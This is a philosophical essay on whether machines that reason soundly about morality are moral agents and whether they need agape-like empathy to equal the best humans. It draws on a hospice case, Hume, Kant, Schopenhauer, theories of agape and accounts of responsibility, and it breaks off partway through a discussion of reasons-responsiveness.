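# Do artificial moral agents need agape-like empathy to equal the most moral humans?

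## The question and its terms

An artificial moral agent is a machine that can act morally and is responsible for what it does. Philosophers disagree over whether any such machine exists or could exist. According to one argument, a machine that reasons from sound moral principles could be a moral agent, and its responsibility would grow with its capacity to reason, just as adults bear more responsibility than children. On this view, the machine would equal the most moral humans only if it also felt something like agape, the Greek word Christian writers adopted for unconditional love of everyone.

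Suppose a man is dying of lung cancer on a hospice ward, and a devoted nurse has the night shift. He becomes short of breath. More morphine, within the limits his doctor set, would ease him but make him drowsier in the little time he has left. She asks which he would prefer, and raises the dose when he chooses relief. He asks whether he will live out the week, and she tells him that he probably won't. Then she phones his daughter, who quarrelled with him years ago but wanted to know if his condition changed. Now suppose a machine has the shift instead. It does the same things in the same order, all of them right, and can give the same reasons: the choice about his own pain belongs to him, he asked a straight question, and his daughter has little time. But the machine feels nothing, whereas the nurse is afraid with him and sorry for him.

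That last sentence is a stipulation, not a finding about any real machine. Véliz (2021) imagines something similar in *Moral zombies*. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity and protect vulnerable people just as humans do, without ever feeling pain, pleasure, empathy or guilt. The machine on the ward can be less like a human than these zombies are. It has to match the nurse's decisions about her patient, but it can differ from her in every other way.

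Is the machine a moral agent, or only a very good instrument? If it gets the dose wrong and the man suffers, how much of the blame belongs to the machine, and how much to the people who built it and put it there? If the night goes well, how should the praise be divided between them? And is the machine morally as good as she is?

### Three claims

Each question has a claim to go with it:

1. The sufficiency claim: sound moral reasoning is enough to make a machine a moral agent.
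2. The scaling claim: a moral agent's responsibility grows with its capacity to reason.
3. The equivalence claim: a machine equals the most moral humans only if it has agape-like empathy.

Sound moral reasoning means drawing correct conclusions about what to do from defensible moral principles and the facts of the case. The machine does this when it concludes that the man should get a higher dose, based on his right to decide about his own pain and his answer to the question.

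You can accept the sufficiency claim and deny the scaling claim, although the two sound like one argument. Responsibility might have a threshold, so that every agent above it is fully responsible for what it does, however clever it is. Or responsibility might grow with something other than reasoning, such as control over the outcome. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate agency from responsibility even further, allowing for moral agents that have no free will, mental states or responsibility. Their "moral agent" has to meet fewer conditions than the one in the sufficiency claim, so they are not quite defending that claim.

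You can also accept the scaling claim and deny the equivalence claim. Someone who thinks morality is entirely a matter of reason will hold that a better reasoner bears more responsibility, and also that a flawless one would equal the best humans without loving anybody. *Not Just for Therapy Chatbots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar intuition as common among people who work on AI safety, namely that true morality comes from reason and that anguish at the sight of a starving child gets in the way of impartiality. The essay grants that such feelings do get in the way, but still counts compassion, with an emotional component, as a key part of morality in both humans and AI systems.

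Rejecting the sufficiency claim doesn't decide the other two either. Véliz rejects it because she thinks a being that feels nothing cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons. She could still hold that responsibility grows with reasoning among humans. Her view also implies that a machine would need feelings to be a moral agent at all, which is different from needing to love everyone to be among the best. The philosopher Misselhorn takes a position in between, holding that some artificial systems can be moral agents in a basic sense but would fall short of "full ethical agents" comparable to human beings.

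The equivalence claim is that artificial moral agents can equal the most moral humans only if they have agape-like empathy. This makes such empathy necessary but does not imply that it is sufficient. A machine that has it could still make mistakes, such as mishandling a patient's morphine.

### Agents, patients and feeling

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. A man in a hospital bed is both while he is awake, and he could wrong his daughter by refusing to see her. If he slips into a coma, he can no longer decide or answer for anything, but it still matters morally what people do to him. An infant is likewise a moral patient but not a moral agent.

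*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes agents, who have responsibilities, from patients, who have rights. It adds that people normally take all agents to be patients too. The machine on the ward might be an exception. If the sufficiency claim is true, and if only a being that can feel has interests, then the machine has substantial duties to the man but nobody has any duties to the machine. No human has been in that position, which may partly explain why intuitions about the case are so unsteady.

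Some writers use "artificial moral agent" more loosely, in the way software engineers speak of agents, and then questions of responsibility don't arise. The philosopher James Moor's classification of 2006, which the same survey sets out, helps to sort the uses:

- An ethical impact agent is a machine whose operation has moral consequences, such as a robot jockey.
- An implicit ethical agent has its ethics built in by design, as a safe autopilot does.
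- An explicit ethical agent works out what to do by ethical reasoning, for instance by using formal methods to estimate utility.
- A full ethical agent makes explicit ethical judgments and can reasonably justify them. In Véliz's summary of Moor it also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The machine in the case falls between the last two, though not neatly. It judges and gives its reasons, which is more than estimating utility, but it has no consciousness. Véliz thinks nothing can fall between them, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately unless it could feel. On her view, the machine could never be a moral agent, however well it behaved.

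The machine "feels nothing" in the sense that it has neither phenomenal consciousness nor sentience. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is for a nurse but presumably not for a drip stand. Sentience is the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, and Véliz points out that one can conceive of experience without it.

*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. If so, it makes no sense to blame a machine that lacks such experiences for a wrong dose. A defender of the sufficiency claim has to explain what blaming it would mean.

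### What empathy would add

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", and before that people mostly spoke of sympathy. Researchers have since used "empathy" for several different things. Three of them matter in the nurse's case, and each adds something different.

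Cognitive empathy is knowing what another being thinks or feels. For example, a patient jokes about the hospital food, and his nurse sees from his grip on the bed rail that he is terrified. If she missed this, she might laugh and leave the room. Cognitive empathy therefore affects what she decides, and a machine that decides as well as she does must have it or something that serves the same function. The machine need not be conscious or sentient for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as cognitive empathy when someone merely infers that a person is sad from a diagnosis of depression and knowledge of what depression is. A machine could likewise infer fear from breathing, posture and words without feeling afraid.

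One objection is that empathy often means knowing a feeling from the inside. Véliz holds that nobody understands what it is to inflict pain without having felt some. Any pain is enough for her, so someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. On this view, the machine would know that the man is afraid without knowing what fear is like. The case assumes that this gap would never affect what the machine did for him.

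Affective empathy is feeling something of what another being feels because that being feels it. The nurse's own chest tightens as her patient struggles for air, but she knows that the fear is his. The encyclopedia uses this awareness to distinguish empathy proper from emotional contagion, such as panic spreading through a crowd. Sharing his fear may make it urgent to her in a way that a chart would not, and he may be less alone with it. It may also do harm, because a nurse can be so overwhelmed by what she shares that she has no attention left for the patient. Her empathy then turns into personal distress, a feeling about herself, and she wants to get out of the room. People in the helping professions also sometimes suffer from compassion fatigue, in which long familiarity with misery wears down their sympathy.

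Empathic concern, which many writers call sympathy or compassion, is felt care for another's good. It need not copy the other's feeling. In the coma example, the unconscious man has no fear left to share, but the nurse can still be sorry for him and want his daughter to arrive in time. *The Nature of Empathy* makes the same distinction between concern for the other and the empathiser's own distress. How shared feeling and concern are connected is an empirical question. Sharing someone's pain can lead to concern for that person but does not always do so, and concern may require only the detached recognition that someone is in trouble.

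In the night-shift example, empathic concern adds a motive. The nurse and the machine raise the dose to the same level, but she does so because she cares about the man, and the machine does so because its principles and the facts support it. The equivalence claim depends on whether that difference in motive matters morally.

Authors draw these boundaries differently. The psychologist Martin Hoffman counts as empathy any feeling that fits the other's situation better than one's own, even if the other does not share it. His definition covers the sadness of someone watching a child who plays happily because she doesn't know she is gravely ill. Other authors would deny that this is empathy, since the child isn't sad. So when a study reports that empathy helps or harms moral conduct, it helps to check which kind of empathy the researchers measured.

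### Agape

Agape is love for every person, including strangers and enemies, that does not depend on their merit or on getting anything in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) explains that philosophers contrast it with eros, which responds to the beauty or goodness of the one loved.

The nurse's devotion on one night may be agape, or she may just be fond of this patient. She is much closer to agape if the man in the next bed spits at her and once beat his children, and she is as sorry for his suffering and works as hard to ease it, knowing that he will never thank her. "Agape-like empathy" is best understood as empathic concern that extends even to people like him. It cannot mean sharing everyone's feelings, because nobody could do that for a full ward, let alone for the human race.

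Theologians have long disputed whether agape must be felt at all, and the answer matters to the equivalence claim. In *The Philosophy and Social Science of Agape Love*, Enright, Wang Xu and colleagues (2022) define agape as the virtue of freely and unconditionally doing good to people in need, at some sacrifice to oneself. They treat a softened heart as part of agape but not essential to it, because people do not fully control their emotions. A nurse who feels nothing for her patient on a bad night, but decides to serve him for his own good, still shows agape. A machine would not qualify just because tender feeling is inessential, since the definition also requires conscious awareness, motivation and will as well as action. It also requires sacrifice. The nurse gives up sleep and comfort, but it is hard to say what a machine that feels nothing would be giving up.

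### As moral as the best humans

The "most moral humans" in the equivalence claim are moral exemplars, people widely judged to be among the morally best. Equaling them could mean at least three things.

It could mean deciding as well as they do. The case grants the machine this much, for one patient on one night.

Equaling the most moral humans could mean acting as reliably as they do across the whole record. Over a thousand nights, the nurse will sometimes be exhausted, and she will dislike some of her patients. The machine has neither problem but may fail in other ways. Véliz worries that an algorithm only follows proxies for moral reasons. If it is programmed to avoid making people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, it will wrongly withhold a vaccination that a child needs, because the injection would make the child cry. On the ward, the same rule might lead it to hide the truth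 from a man who has asked for it.

Equaling the most moral humans could also mean being as admirable as they are. This depends on why an agent acts and what sort of agent it is, so two agents that behave identically may not be equally admirable. A second nurse might do everything the first one does, just as dependably, because she wants to be head of the ward. Most people would say that her patients are equally well looked after but that she is not as good a person. This doesn't settle whether the machine is like her, because it has no selfish motive.

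The answer, and the kind of evidence relevant to it, may depend on which of the three senses of equality is meant. If equality means deciding as well, empathy is necessary only if an agent can't find the right answers without it. If it means acting as reliably, empathy is necessary only if nothing else would make an agent act reliably. Observation can help with both questions. If equality means being as admirable, the dispute is about what deserves admiration, and a record of conduct can't settle that alone. A critic who values warmth will rank the nurse above the machine, while one who values steady attention to what is right may think the machine lacks nothing.

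A machine could fall short of the most moral humans and still be a moral agent. Véliz denies that machines are moral agents, but she rejects this argument for her conclusion because most competent adults would also fail to qualify if agency required reaching a moral ideal. Still, it is easy to confuse the standard for being a moral agent with the standard for being an excellent one. *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents* (2021), a survey of opinion, includes the statements that machines will be better moral agents than humans and that artificial moral agency is a primitive form that falls short of the human kind. Someone could agree with both by taking "better" to mean more reliable and "primitive" to mean lacking consciousness.

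## Love of neighbour as feeling or as will, from Paul to the twentieth century

The dispute over whether agape must be felt starts from the biblical texts that command it.

### A commandment to love

The command to love your neighbour as yourself comes from Leviticus, in the Hebrew Bible. In the Gospel of Mark, Jesus ranks it beside the command to love God, and Paul tells the Galatians that it fulfils the entire law.

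Paul describes agape most fully in chapter 13 of his first letter to the Corinthians, written in the 50s CE. He says that if he gave away everything he owned, and even gave up his body, but had no love, he would gain nothing. Love is patient and kind, does not envy or boast, and keeps no record of wrongs. Kindness is partly a matter of conduct but envy is a feeling, so the list doesn't settle whether agape is conduct or feeling. The remark about giving everything away implies that someone could do everything an extremely generous person does and still lack what matters. Paul doesn't explain whether the missing thing is a feeling or some other kind of motive.

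The parable of the Good Samaritan, in Luke, presents love of neighbour as both feeling and will. A lawyer asks Jesus who counts as his neighbour, and Jesus describes a man whom robbers have left half dead on the road to Jericho. A priest and a Levite see him and pass by. Then a Samaritan, whose people were on bad terms with the Jews, sees him and feels compassion. He bandages the man's wounds, takes him to an inn and pays for his care. The Greek verb for what the Samaritan feels comes from a word for the guts, so Luke means a feeling. But Jesus ends by telling the lawyer to go and do the same, which is an instruction to act.

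In Matthew, Jesus extends the commandment to love one's neighbour to include enemies. He reasons that God sends sun and rain to good and bad people alike, and that even tax collectors love those who love them back.

This raises a problem, because people can't produce feelings on command. A supervisor can order a nurse to change the dressings of a patient who spits at her. If ordered to be fond of him, she could smile and speak gently, but she couldn't become fond of him by trying. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, then either the commandment isn't about a feeling, or it asks for something indirect, such as becoming a person who would have the feeling. As the philosopher White explains in *Love First*, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr took the more drastic view that human beings cannot fulfil Jesus's demands at all in their present existence, and will do so only when God transforms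 the world.

### How a feeling passes from one person to another

The Scottish philosopher David Hume offered a detailed account of feeling for others in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He called it sympathy, though he meant something closer to what people now call affective empathy. In Hume's chapter *Of the love of fame*, the process goes roughly like this:

1. You notice the signs of a feeling in someone's face or conversation.
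2. You infer the feeling from these signs, which gives you an idea of it.
3. You are always vividly aware of yourself. Because the other person is related to you in some way, part of that vividness passes to your idea of what he feels.
4. The idea becomes so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself.

The last step follows from Hume's theory of the mind, in which the idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in force. As evidence, he points out that people can make themselves ill by thinking about an illness. In the terms of the hospice case, the process begins as cognitive empathy and ends as affective empathy.

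Sympathy also favours some people over others, because the third step depends on how the other person is related to you. All humans resemble one another, so everyone gets some sympathy. But people who share your character, country or language get more, and so do relatives, acquaintances and people who are physically near you. Hume thought that the feelings of people far away have little influence on us. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he denied that human beings have any passion of love for mankind as such. If he was right, nobody feels agape for humanity in general. He accepted that we can feel for almost anyone whose suffering comes close and vividly before us, but he attributed this to sympathy too.

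Hume saw that this partiality was awkward for his own theory that moral approval comes from sympathy. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he notes that we sympathise more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we approve of the same virtues in China as in England. He answers that we correct for our position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a man may love his faithful servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books. He still doesn't rank the servant's character higher, because he knows that Brutus would have impressed him far more in person. We make this correction by taking up "steady and general points of view", from which we consider how a person's character affects those around him. Otherwise everyone would judge from a different position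 and nobody could agree.

The correction works better on judgements than on feelings. Hume admits that we sometimes correct only our language, and that people seldom "heartily love" what is far from them and brings them no benefit. His theory therefore explains how someone could judge everyone impartially, but not how someone could feel for everyone equally.

Adam Smith, Hume's friend, gave a different account of how feelings pass between people. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he observes that if our brother is on the rack while we are comfortable, we can never perceive what he suffers through our senses and can only imagine what we would feel in his place. Sympathy, on his account, therefore depends more on the other person's situation than on his expression. He thinks this is why we can pity a man who has lost his mind and is laughing, or even the dead, who feel nothing.

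Smith also had a correction for partiality, which was to imagine how an impartial spectator, someone well informed but with no stake in the matter, would see what we are doing. In his best-known example, a humane European hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He says some sad things about it and sleeps soundly, though he wouldn't sleep if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith thought benevolence was too feeble to explain this. He credited reason and conscience, the imagined spectator who tells the man that he is only one of the multitude. So although sympathy was central to his theory, Smith turned to reason and conscience when the sufferers were far away. Feeling still had a role, since he added that we heed the spectator out of love for what is honourable and noble.

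### Why Hume thought reason moves no one

Even if reflection corrects the partiality of our feelings, Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone can't move us to act. He divides reasoning into two kinds. One kind compares abstract ideas, as arithmetic does, but a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay a debt or buy something. The other kind discovers causes and effects, but the discovery makes no difference to someone who cares about neither. A nurse may know that morphine will ease a man's breathing, but this gives her no reason to fetch it unless she wants him to be at ease or wants something else that depends on her fetching it, such as keeping her job.

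Hume concludes that reason can only direct an impulse that comes from somewhere else. It can't resist a passion either, because only another impulse could do that. In his view, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose a means that won't work. This is why he calls reason the slave of the passions and says that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He thinks this preference is wrong, but not because of an error of reasoning.

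An obvious objection to Hume is that people often do the right thing calmly, on principle, without noticing any emotion. He replies that some passions, including benevolence and kindness to children, can be so calm that people mistake them for reason, and that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. On his account, a good person needs to care about others, but caring can involve very little emotion at any given moment. Since he says little emotion rather than none, it isn't clear that he could accept a benevolence that nobody had ever felt.

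### Kant's philanthropist

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant agreed that nobody can command a feeling. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he inferred that the commandment to love one's neighbour must refer to "practical" love, which lies in the will and consists in doing good to people out of duty. We can have practical love for someone we dislike, including an enemy. Kant called love as a feeling "pathological", meaning only that it depends on how other people affect us.

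Kant's example is a philanthropist who has always helped people because he feels for them. Then grief absorbs him so much that other people's troubles no longer move him. He can still help, and he makes himself do it only because it is his duty. Kant says his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. He adds that a man who is by nature cold and indifferent to others' suffering can also find in himself a source of far higher worth than a kindly temperament.

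Kant's complaint was that sympathy leads to the right act only by chance. He did not think it spoils a good deed, though readers often take him to mean that. The nurse on the hospice ward might feel so sorry for her patient that she wrongly tells him he will live to see the spring, although he asked her for the truth. Kant said that helping from sympathy deserves praise and encouragement, but he reserved esteem for acts done because they are right.

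Hume would describe Kant's philanthropist differently. Both thought the merit of an action lies in its motive, as Hume says plainly in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*. Kant finds duty with no inclination behind it, but Hume could find a calm benevolence that has outlasted the warmer feelings. We know calm passions mostly by their effects, and the man does the same thing on either description, so the example shows only that someone can help without feeling sympathy at the time, not which description is right.

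Kant had to explain separately how duty moves anyone to act, and his explanation also involves a feeling. He said that awareness of the moral law produces respect for it, a feeling that reason itself generates. So the philanthropist lacks sympathy but still feels respect. A machine that felt nothing would resemble him less than it first appears to, unless some kind of respect can exist without being felt.

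### The duty to visit the sick

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant repeated that a duty to feel love would be absurd. But he thought that someone who keeps helping others, and sees that the help works, often comes to love them eventually.

Kant also said that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our sympathetic feelings. In his view, we shouldn't avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where poor people live to spare ourselves the pain of seeing them. He explained that nature gave us sympathy to do what the thought of duty alone would not.

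This looks like a concession to Hume, though its size depends on what sympathy does. Sympathy may strengthen a weak will, and an agent whose will never weakened could then do without it. Or it may help people notice who needs help, in which case an agent without it would need another way to notice. Either way, Kant valued sympathy for its effects and did not think it gave an act its worth. He also set limits to sympathy, arguing that if I let a friend's pain infect me when I can do nothing about it, two people suffer instead of one, and nobody can have a duty to increase the suffering in the world.

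### Schopenhauer's objection

Arthur Schopenhauer took the opposite view of Kant's philanthropist. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he called the example an apotheosis of lovelessness and countered it with Paul's remark about giving everything away without love.

Schopenhauer's own argument starts from three basic incentives: egoism, which seeks one's own good; malice, which seeks another's harm; and compassion, which seeks another's good. An action has moral worth only if its ultimate aim is another person's good. This requires the other person's suffering to move me directly, much as my own would. Being moved in that way is compassion, so compassion is the only motive with moral worth. Respect for a law can't replace it, because Schopenhauer thought that an "ought" has no force apart from reward and punishment, so anyone who obeys it is really acting from egoism. In his main work,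 *The World as Will and Representation*, he had already said that all genuine love, which he called agape, is compassion.

Schopenhauer supported this with a story about two young men, Caius and Titus. Each plans to murder a rival in love, sure he won't be caught, but changes his mind. Caius explains that he couldn't will the principle of his action as a law for everyone, or he cites some other philosopher's theory. Titus says that when he began making the arrangements, he saw for the first time what was about to happen to the other man, and he pitied him. Schopenhauer asked which was the better man and expected everyone to choose Titus.

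Many people will prefer Titus, who spared his rival out of pity, to Caius, who reasoned his way to the same decision. But if Titus had been too tired or distracted to feel pity that evening, he would have killed his rival, whereas Caius would have spared his whenever he reasoned clearly. The story is good evidence that people admire compassion, but weaker evidence that they admire nothing else. It also depends on Schopenhauer making Caius unattractive. The contrast would be less stark if Caius had said that his rival had as much right to live as he did.

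Schopenhauer partly anticipated the worry that compassion fails when people are tired. He said compassion need not stir on every occasion. A person who has once understood the suffering that injustice causes adopts a principle of harming nobody, which works like a reservoir, storing compassion for when the feeling is absent. Such a person may behave just like Kant's philanthropist, though their principles come from different sources. An agent that has never felt compassion could still have a good will on Kant's account, but on Schopenhauer's its principle would have no stored compassion to draw on.

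### Unmotivated love, equal regard and vulnerability

In the 1930s the Swedish theologian Anders Nygren gave agape its most austere definition. In *Agape and Eros* he called it "unmotivated", meaning that nothing about the person loved explains it. God doesn't love people because they deserve it, and his love gives them a value they did not have. When Christians love their neighbours, God's love passes through them. White reports that Nygren saw forgiveness as the clearest expression of agape, because to forgive is to set aside what someone owes you. Critics have objected that such love seems to leave no place for justice. It also seems impersonal, since a patient may want his nurse's love to depend partly on who he is.

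The American ethicist Gene Outka gave a less emotional account in *Agape* (1972), interpreting neighbour-love as equal regard. This means valuing someone as a human being, whatever he has done and whether or not he is likeable, and never withdrawing that regard. Love then has an object, the person's humanity, and looks like something people could practise. But equal regard is close to what many philosophers call respect, and it is hard to see why it would require any tenderness. Most of the Christian writers Outka surveyed took neighbour-love to include everyone, although the Swiss theologian Karl Barth confined it to fellow Christians.

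David Velleman tried to restore feeling to the account of love without making love partial. In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), he described love as an awareness of someone's value that disarms our emotional defences and leaves us vulnerable to that person. He held that everyone has this value, and that respect is the least we must give in response to it and love is the most we can give. He thought people love so few others because their emotional capacity is limited.

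Martin Luther King Jr., who brought agape into politics, described it in a 1957 sermon as an understanding goodwill toward everyone, compatible with disliking someone and disapproving of what he does. *Agape Love and the Problem of Respect*, a short essay, argues that such goodwill can be disrespectful. Its example is Mark, a conservative Christian who tries to persuade the gay people in his community to change because he loves them and believes that their eternal happiness depends on it. Jason, a gay man, feels violated and attacks Mark, who goes on loving him and trying to change him. Mark means well, but he presumes to decide what is good for Jason. Mark could avoid the disrespect by merely refraining from harming Jason, but the essay argues that agape would then lose its power to repair a community.

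One answer is that Mark doesn't love Jason well enough. Johnson (2020), in *Universal Love as a Moral Ideal*, a secular defence of loving everyone, identifies four elements of love: benevolence, consideration, a sense of the other's importance, and receptivity. Receptivity, the ability to be with someone without imposing careless or compulsive expectations on them, restrains the other three. Mark has plenty of benevolence but little receptivity. Johnson extends this love to every living thing but does not decide whether anyone ought to live by it.

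### Loving people you have never met

White also thinks love includes respect for people's choices, and has a more ambitious proposal about how anyone could love everyone. Loving a particular person requires at least slight acquaintance, perhaps through a photograph or a letter, and nobody has that with billions of people. Loving "humanity" as a single thing is possible, but it doesn't amount to loving each person, because someone can love a team and despise several of its players.

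White's alternative begins with the example of Jack Miller, who spends a good deal of money on toys for the children at a family reunion. He hasn't met many of them and isn't sure how many there are, so he can't love each one in particular. He loves the Millers, whoever they are, and any new Miller is automatically included. This is more than loving the family as an institution, which a patriarch could do while having no time for most of its members. White calls Jack's kind of love general love, and defines agape as general love for all human beings.

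Someone with agape, or general love, is disposed both to feel moved by anyone's troubles and to treat everyone's interests as reasons to act. She can't feel for everyone at once, but her love remains when she has no capacity left to feel, just as you still love a friend on a day when you are too exhausted to feel anything for him. General love can even extend to people who are hard to love. Jack can't stand his bigoted uncle Gary, but he can love him as one of the Millers. General love doesn't replace love of particular people, though. Jack's sister would be hurt to learn that he loved her only as he loves Gary.

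The Miller case makes it plausible that love can have this general form. It is weaker evidence that people could feel such love for the whole human race, because Jack and the children are related by blood, and Hume said that kinship strengthens sympathy. White also points to people who are deeply affected by those around them, even strangers, but they have at least met those strangers.

Enright and colleagues distinguish agape, which they say goes to specific people, from a general feeling of love for humanity. They cite the philosopher Peter Kreeft, who also sees agape as a gift to particular people, and contrast him with writers who define it as altruistic love for all. The two views are compatible if love for everyone is a standing disposition that leads someone to help particular people, such as the man in the next bed.

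White doesn't think that most people should have agape. So many people are in desperate need that someone who loved them all would never have time for her friends, just as a mother whose son is dying of leukaemia has little left for anyone else. White concludes that we should approximate agape as far as our other loves allow, and that the least demanding approximation is to respect everyone. This challenges the equivalence claim. If White is right, some of the best people may not have full agape, and a machine wouldn't need it to equal them.

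### Three readings of agape-like empathy

The phrase "agape-like empathy" can mean at least three things:

- a settled will to everyone's good
- felt concern for everyone
- sharing everyone's feelings

A settled will to everyone's good is roughly Kant's practical love, or King's goodwill. An agent with such a will takes each person's good as a reason to act, even when it dislikes the person or gets nothing back. This will extends easily to strangers and enemies because it doesn't depend on their relation to the agent. But it is odd to call it empathy, since the agent need not feel anything in response to another person. On this reading, the equivalence claim also adds little, because an agent that reasons from sound principles and reliably acts on its conclusions may already have such a will, unless having a will requires consciousness.

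Felt concern for everyone requires more, because the agent must be able to feel, and other people's good and harm must affect it. The concern can be a disposition, as in White's account, so the agent doesn't have to feel sorry for billions of people at once. But it must be ready to feel sorry for anyone it encounters, including people it has good reason to dislike. Schopenhauer would require at least this, although he would let the agent rely on principles when the feeling is absent. This reading is the most useful for the equivalence claim because it clearly adds something to sound reasoning.

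Nobody could share everyone's feelings at once. Even an agent who was ready to share only the feelings of each person she met would risk constant personal distress, and Kant would ask what good sharing their feelings did when she couldn't help them. Sharing a feeling also requires the ability to have it. Hume thought people enter into one another's feelings because human minds are alike. An agent that had never been afraid might care that a man was afraid, but it could hardly share his fear.

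The two parts of the phrase "agape-like empathy" also conflict, especially when the phrase refers to feeling. Empathy favours people who are near us and like us, as Hume argued and as psychologists have since tested in experiments, while agape makes no such distinction. The parable of the Good Samaritan doesn't resolve this conflict. The Samaritan helps a man from another people, but the man is lying in front of him, and Hume would expect that nearness to make some difference. Nobody in the parable has to feel for a distant stranger. An agent with felt concern for everyone would have to, and it couldn't rely on sympathy, as Hume describes it, to do so. The agent can judge that the stranger matters as much as someone nearby, but the feeling may not follow, and in Hume's experience it seldom did.

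## Why adults are blamed more than children, and what follows for machines, 1932 to today

The scaling claim, that a moral agent's responsibility grows with its capacity to reason, seems plausible mostly because we blame children less than adults. Suppose a six-year-old girl visiting her grandfather on a hospice ward presses some buttons on his morphine pump and gives him a dangerous dose. Her parents will be horrified and may tell her off, but they won't blame her as they would blame a nurse who did the same thing out of boredom. Unlike the girl, the nurse could work out what the buttons do and why it matters. If that explains the difference, a machine that reasons better than the nurse might bear even more responsibility than she does. But adults differ from children in many other ways, and one of those might be the explanation instead.

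### How children come to reason about right and wrong

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made an early and influential study of how children judge wrongdoing in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). He told children pairs of stories and asked them which child was naughtier. In one pair, a boy opens a door without knowing that a tray of cups is behind it, and breaks all the cups. Another boy breaks a single cup while climbing up to steal jam. Younger children tended to say that the first boy was naughtier because he broke more cups, whereas older children paid more attention to what each boy was trying to do. Piaget concluded that children start by obeying rules that adults hand down, and gradually come to see rules as agreements between equals.

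From the late 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended this work to adolescents and adults. His best-known dilemma asks whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, when he can't afford it and the druggist won't lower the price. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their answers, sorting them into six stages that run from avoiding punishment, through winning approval and upholding the law, to principles of justice that anyone could accept whatever their position. Someone at any stage could be for or against the theft.

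If moral reasoning develops along a scale like this, one agent can reason better than another, and a machine could score higher than every human. But the scores are based on what people say about an imaginary theft. Someone who reasons well about Heinz may still steal, and psychologists have generally found only a modest link between the scores and conduct.

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scale left out care. She compared the answers of two children, Jake and Amy. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worried that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife sicker and alone, and she thought the couple should talk to the druggist or find another way to pay. Amy scored lower, but Gilligan thought Amy was working on a different problem, how to keep these people from hurting or abandoning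 one another. Gilligan also argued that the scale undervalued women's reasoning. Later reviews found little difference between the sexes in Kohlberg's scores, which weakens her claim about women but not her claim that the scale leaves something out.

Gilligan's "care" includes both noticing who will be hurt and minding that they will be. The machine on the ward can notice, since it phones the dying man's estranged daughter. If moral competence also includes minding, a machine could reach the top of Kohlberg's scale and still lack part of what children acquire as they grow up.

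### Why parents only half resent a child

In his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson instead started his account of responsibility from how people respond to one another. He focused on what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show us.

*Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* (Carty, 2025) sets out Strawson's two main reasons for withdrawing attitudes such as resentment. An excuse removes the appearance of ill will, for example because someone pushed the nurse's arm or she couldn't have known that the pump was faulty. We still see her as a person we could resent on another occasion. With an exemption, we stop seeing someone as a fitting target, either temporarily because the circumstances are abnormal, or for longer because the person can't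 take part in ordinary relationships. We then take an "objective" attitude and treat the person as someone to manage, cure or train. An Open University course on Strawson compares this to the way we might regard a machine. People would therefore have to stop taking the objective attitude to an actual machine before they could resent it.

Children are only partly exempt from blame. Strawson said that they are increasingly capable of having and receiving the full range of human attitudes but aren't there yet, so parents' treatment of them has to be a shifting compromise in which "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." A father who tells his small son that biting hurts people's feelings is mostly teaching him, but he is mostly hurt when he says much the same thing to a spiteful fifteen-year-old.

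Strawson's account also makes adults more responsible than children, but only partly because they reason better. A child becomes a fitting target of resentment by becoming able to take part in relationships, which involves feeling guilt and gratitude as well as drawing correct conclusions. On this view, a machine that reasoned better every year but never acquired these feelings might remain permanently exempt from blame.

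Philosophers also dispute whether reactive attitudes can support fine degrees of responsibility. Some of Strawson's followers hold that people are responsible because they are fitting targets of such attitudes. The philosopher Shawn Wang objects that the attitudes are too coarse to match small differences in responsibility. In his example, Heru and Henry both steal from Ann. Heru is slightly less morally competent and therefore slightly less responsible, but Ann's resentment can't vary by so small an amount. Carty replies that emotions are more finely graded than Wang allows. Fear, for instance, varies closely with a threat's size, speed and distance from safety. Parents also make many small adjustments over the years in how much a child's goodwill matters to them. Carty claims only that attitudes can sometimes match such small differences. That is plausible for a parent who has known a child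 from birth, but Ann has no such history with Heru, and nobody has one with a machine.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

A third approach looks at what an agent can do with reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed it in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they argued that a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a "reasons-responsive" mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, explain that this has two parts:

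- Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. It has to be regular, which means that the agent recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an outsider could understand.
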